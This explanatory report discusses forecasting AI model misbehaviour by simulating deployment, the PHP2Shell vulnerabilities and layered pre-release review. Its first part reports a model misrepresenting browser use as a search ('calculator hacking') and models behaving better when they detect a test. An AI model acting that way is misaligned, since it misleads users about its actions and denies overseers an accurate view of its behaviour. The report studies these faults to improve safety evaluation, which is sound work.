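In the technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report more mixed results. They compared the method with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the older tests did so in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Many rates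 had barely moved. Among the 11 that had changed substantially, the simulation's forecast was closer in eight.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, which engineers may be able to reduce. They froze their forecasts before looking at the real results, but used a method they had improved after GPT-5.4's release, so the published accuracy may be slightly better than that of a forecast made entirely beforehand.

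Calculator hacking is also the best argument for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later applied the simulation to that release, their automated audit of the replies found it. A company can decide that a new fault needs attention without knowing exactly how common it will be.

Models also rarely classify the simulation as a test, which is an advantage because a model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

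The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A fault that appeared once in a million messages would still occur 1,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily. The simulation also relies on what people asked an older model, so it may miss what they will attempt with a more capable one. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for rare but severe dangers.

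A developer can run rehearsals of this kind before its own staff start using a model. OpenAI used 120,000 records of employees working with GPT-5.4 agents to simulate their use of GPT-5.5. Another model imitated the files and tools, so GPT-5.5 could not damage live systems. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI got this warning earlier than it would have from a review before public release, but the simulation still required a trained model.

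### The PHP flaws and AI-driven discovery

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind most websites, released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell. In one, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

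PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had found the first signs of this problem two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing a flaw found by an outside audit. The security team suspected an attack might be possible but could not find one. It designed several repairs, each with a drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree which repair to use, so the work stalled and restarted over several months.

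On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The foundation then made the repair its top priority, and users received it ten weeks later. The foundation calls the earlier delay a "structural failure" and says the security team is changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

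The case shows the limits of early detection. The team had a two-year head start but no agreed way to choose between imperfect repairs. Like a review board, it needed the power to act on its findings.

AI tools make it easier to search for flaws, but people still have to examine the results. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) says the team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicated others or described problems nobody could reproduce, about seven for every published vulnerability. Ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. The team uses AI to group and test reports, but a person makes every decision, and there is still a backlog.

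Attackers can use similar tools. If two organisations report the same underlying flaw on the same day, a developer can't count on it staying unknown. A late fix also has to reach everyone who uses the software. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the patch.

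The damage so far seems smaller than many people feared. Hunt (2026) noted in *Weekly Update 527* that the predicted catastrophe had not happened. He doubted that quick patching was the reason, because a huge number of neglected websites would have been easy targets if the flaws had been easy to exploit. A day later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network linked to the US government. The flaws were therefore dangerous in some settings, even if they did not threaten every website equally.

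*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical problems in November, including an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. A team that rushes out a repair still needs someone to test it, even if the testing has to happen after release.

Better tools also give companies a reason to recheck suspected flaws they once dismissed. In Microsoft's final review, the central team already re-examines bugs that staff first classed as security problems and later dismissed. An AI developer could do the same whenever it gains access to a model much better at finding flaws. In PHP's case, a new search for an attack based on the 2024 finding might have settled the argument about whether to accept an imperfect repair.

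### What is left for the final review

Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, early checks catch 60 per cent of the flaws they can examine, and a final review catches 70 per cent of those that reach it. The number left after both depends on whether the two stages catch different flaws, and on how many of the flaws already exist when the early checks take place.

| Flaws that reach users | Early checks only | Final review only | Both |
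|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws exist early, and misses are independent | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| All flaws exist early, but early checks catch only flaws that the final review would also catch | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Half of the flaws appear only after training, and misses are independent | 70 | 30 | 21 |

The final review is still needed in all of these cases. It can be much lighter when the two stages miss flaws independently and all the flaws are present at the early checks. Even if it then caught only 25 per cent of the remaining 40 flaws, no more would reach users than if the company had relied on the full final review alone. When both stages find the same flaws, early checks may save repair time but don't make the product safer. When half of the flaws appear only after training, 70 of the 100 flaws are left for the final review.

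Final reviewers of ordinary code, data records and access settings can therefore spend most of their time confirming that the early checks happened and testing a sample. Many routine software changes need no separate final approval, which fits DORA's findings on outside approval. A model's capabilities and behaviour need a full review at the end, because the version that users will receive doesn't exist until then.

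Lipner and Howard consider attacking the finished product during the final review a poor way to make it secure but a good way to find out whether the earlier work succeeded. If the test finds many flaws, the team should fix them and also go back to the stage that let them through. If a tester at the retailer could read a stranger's order the week before launch, the company would need to fix the code and also ask why its designers had given a chatbot access to every customer's orders.
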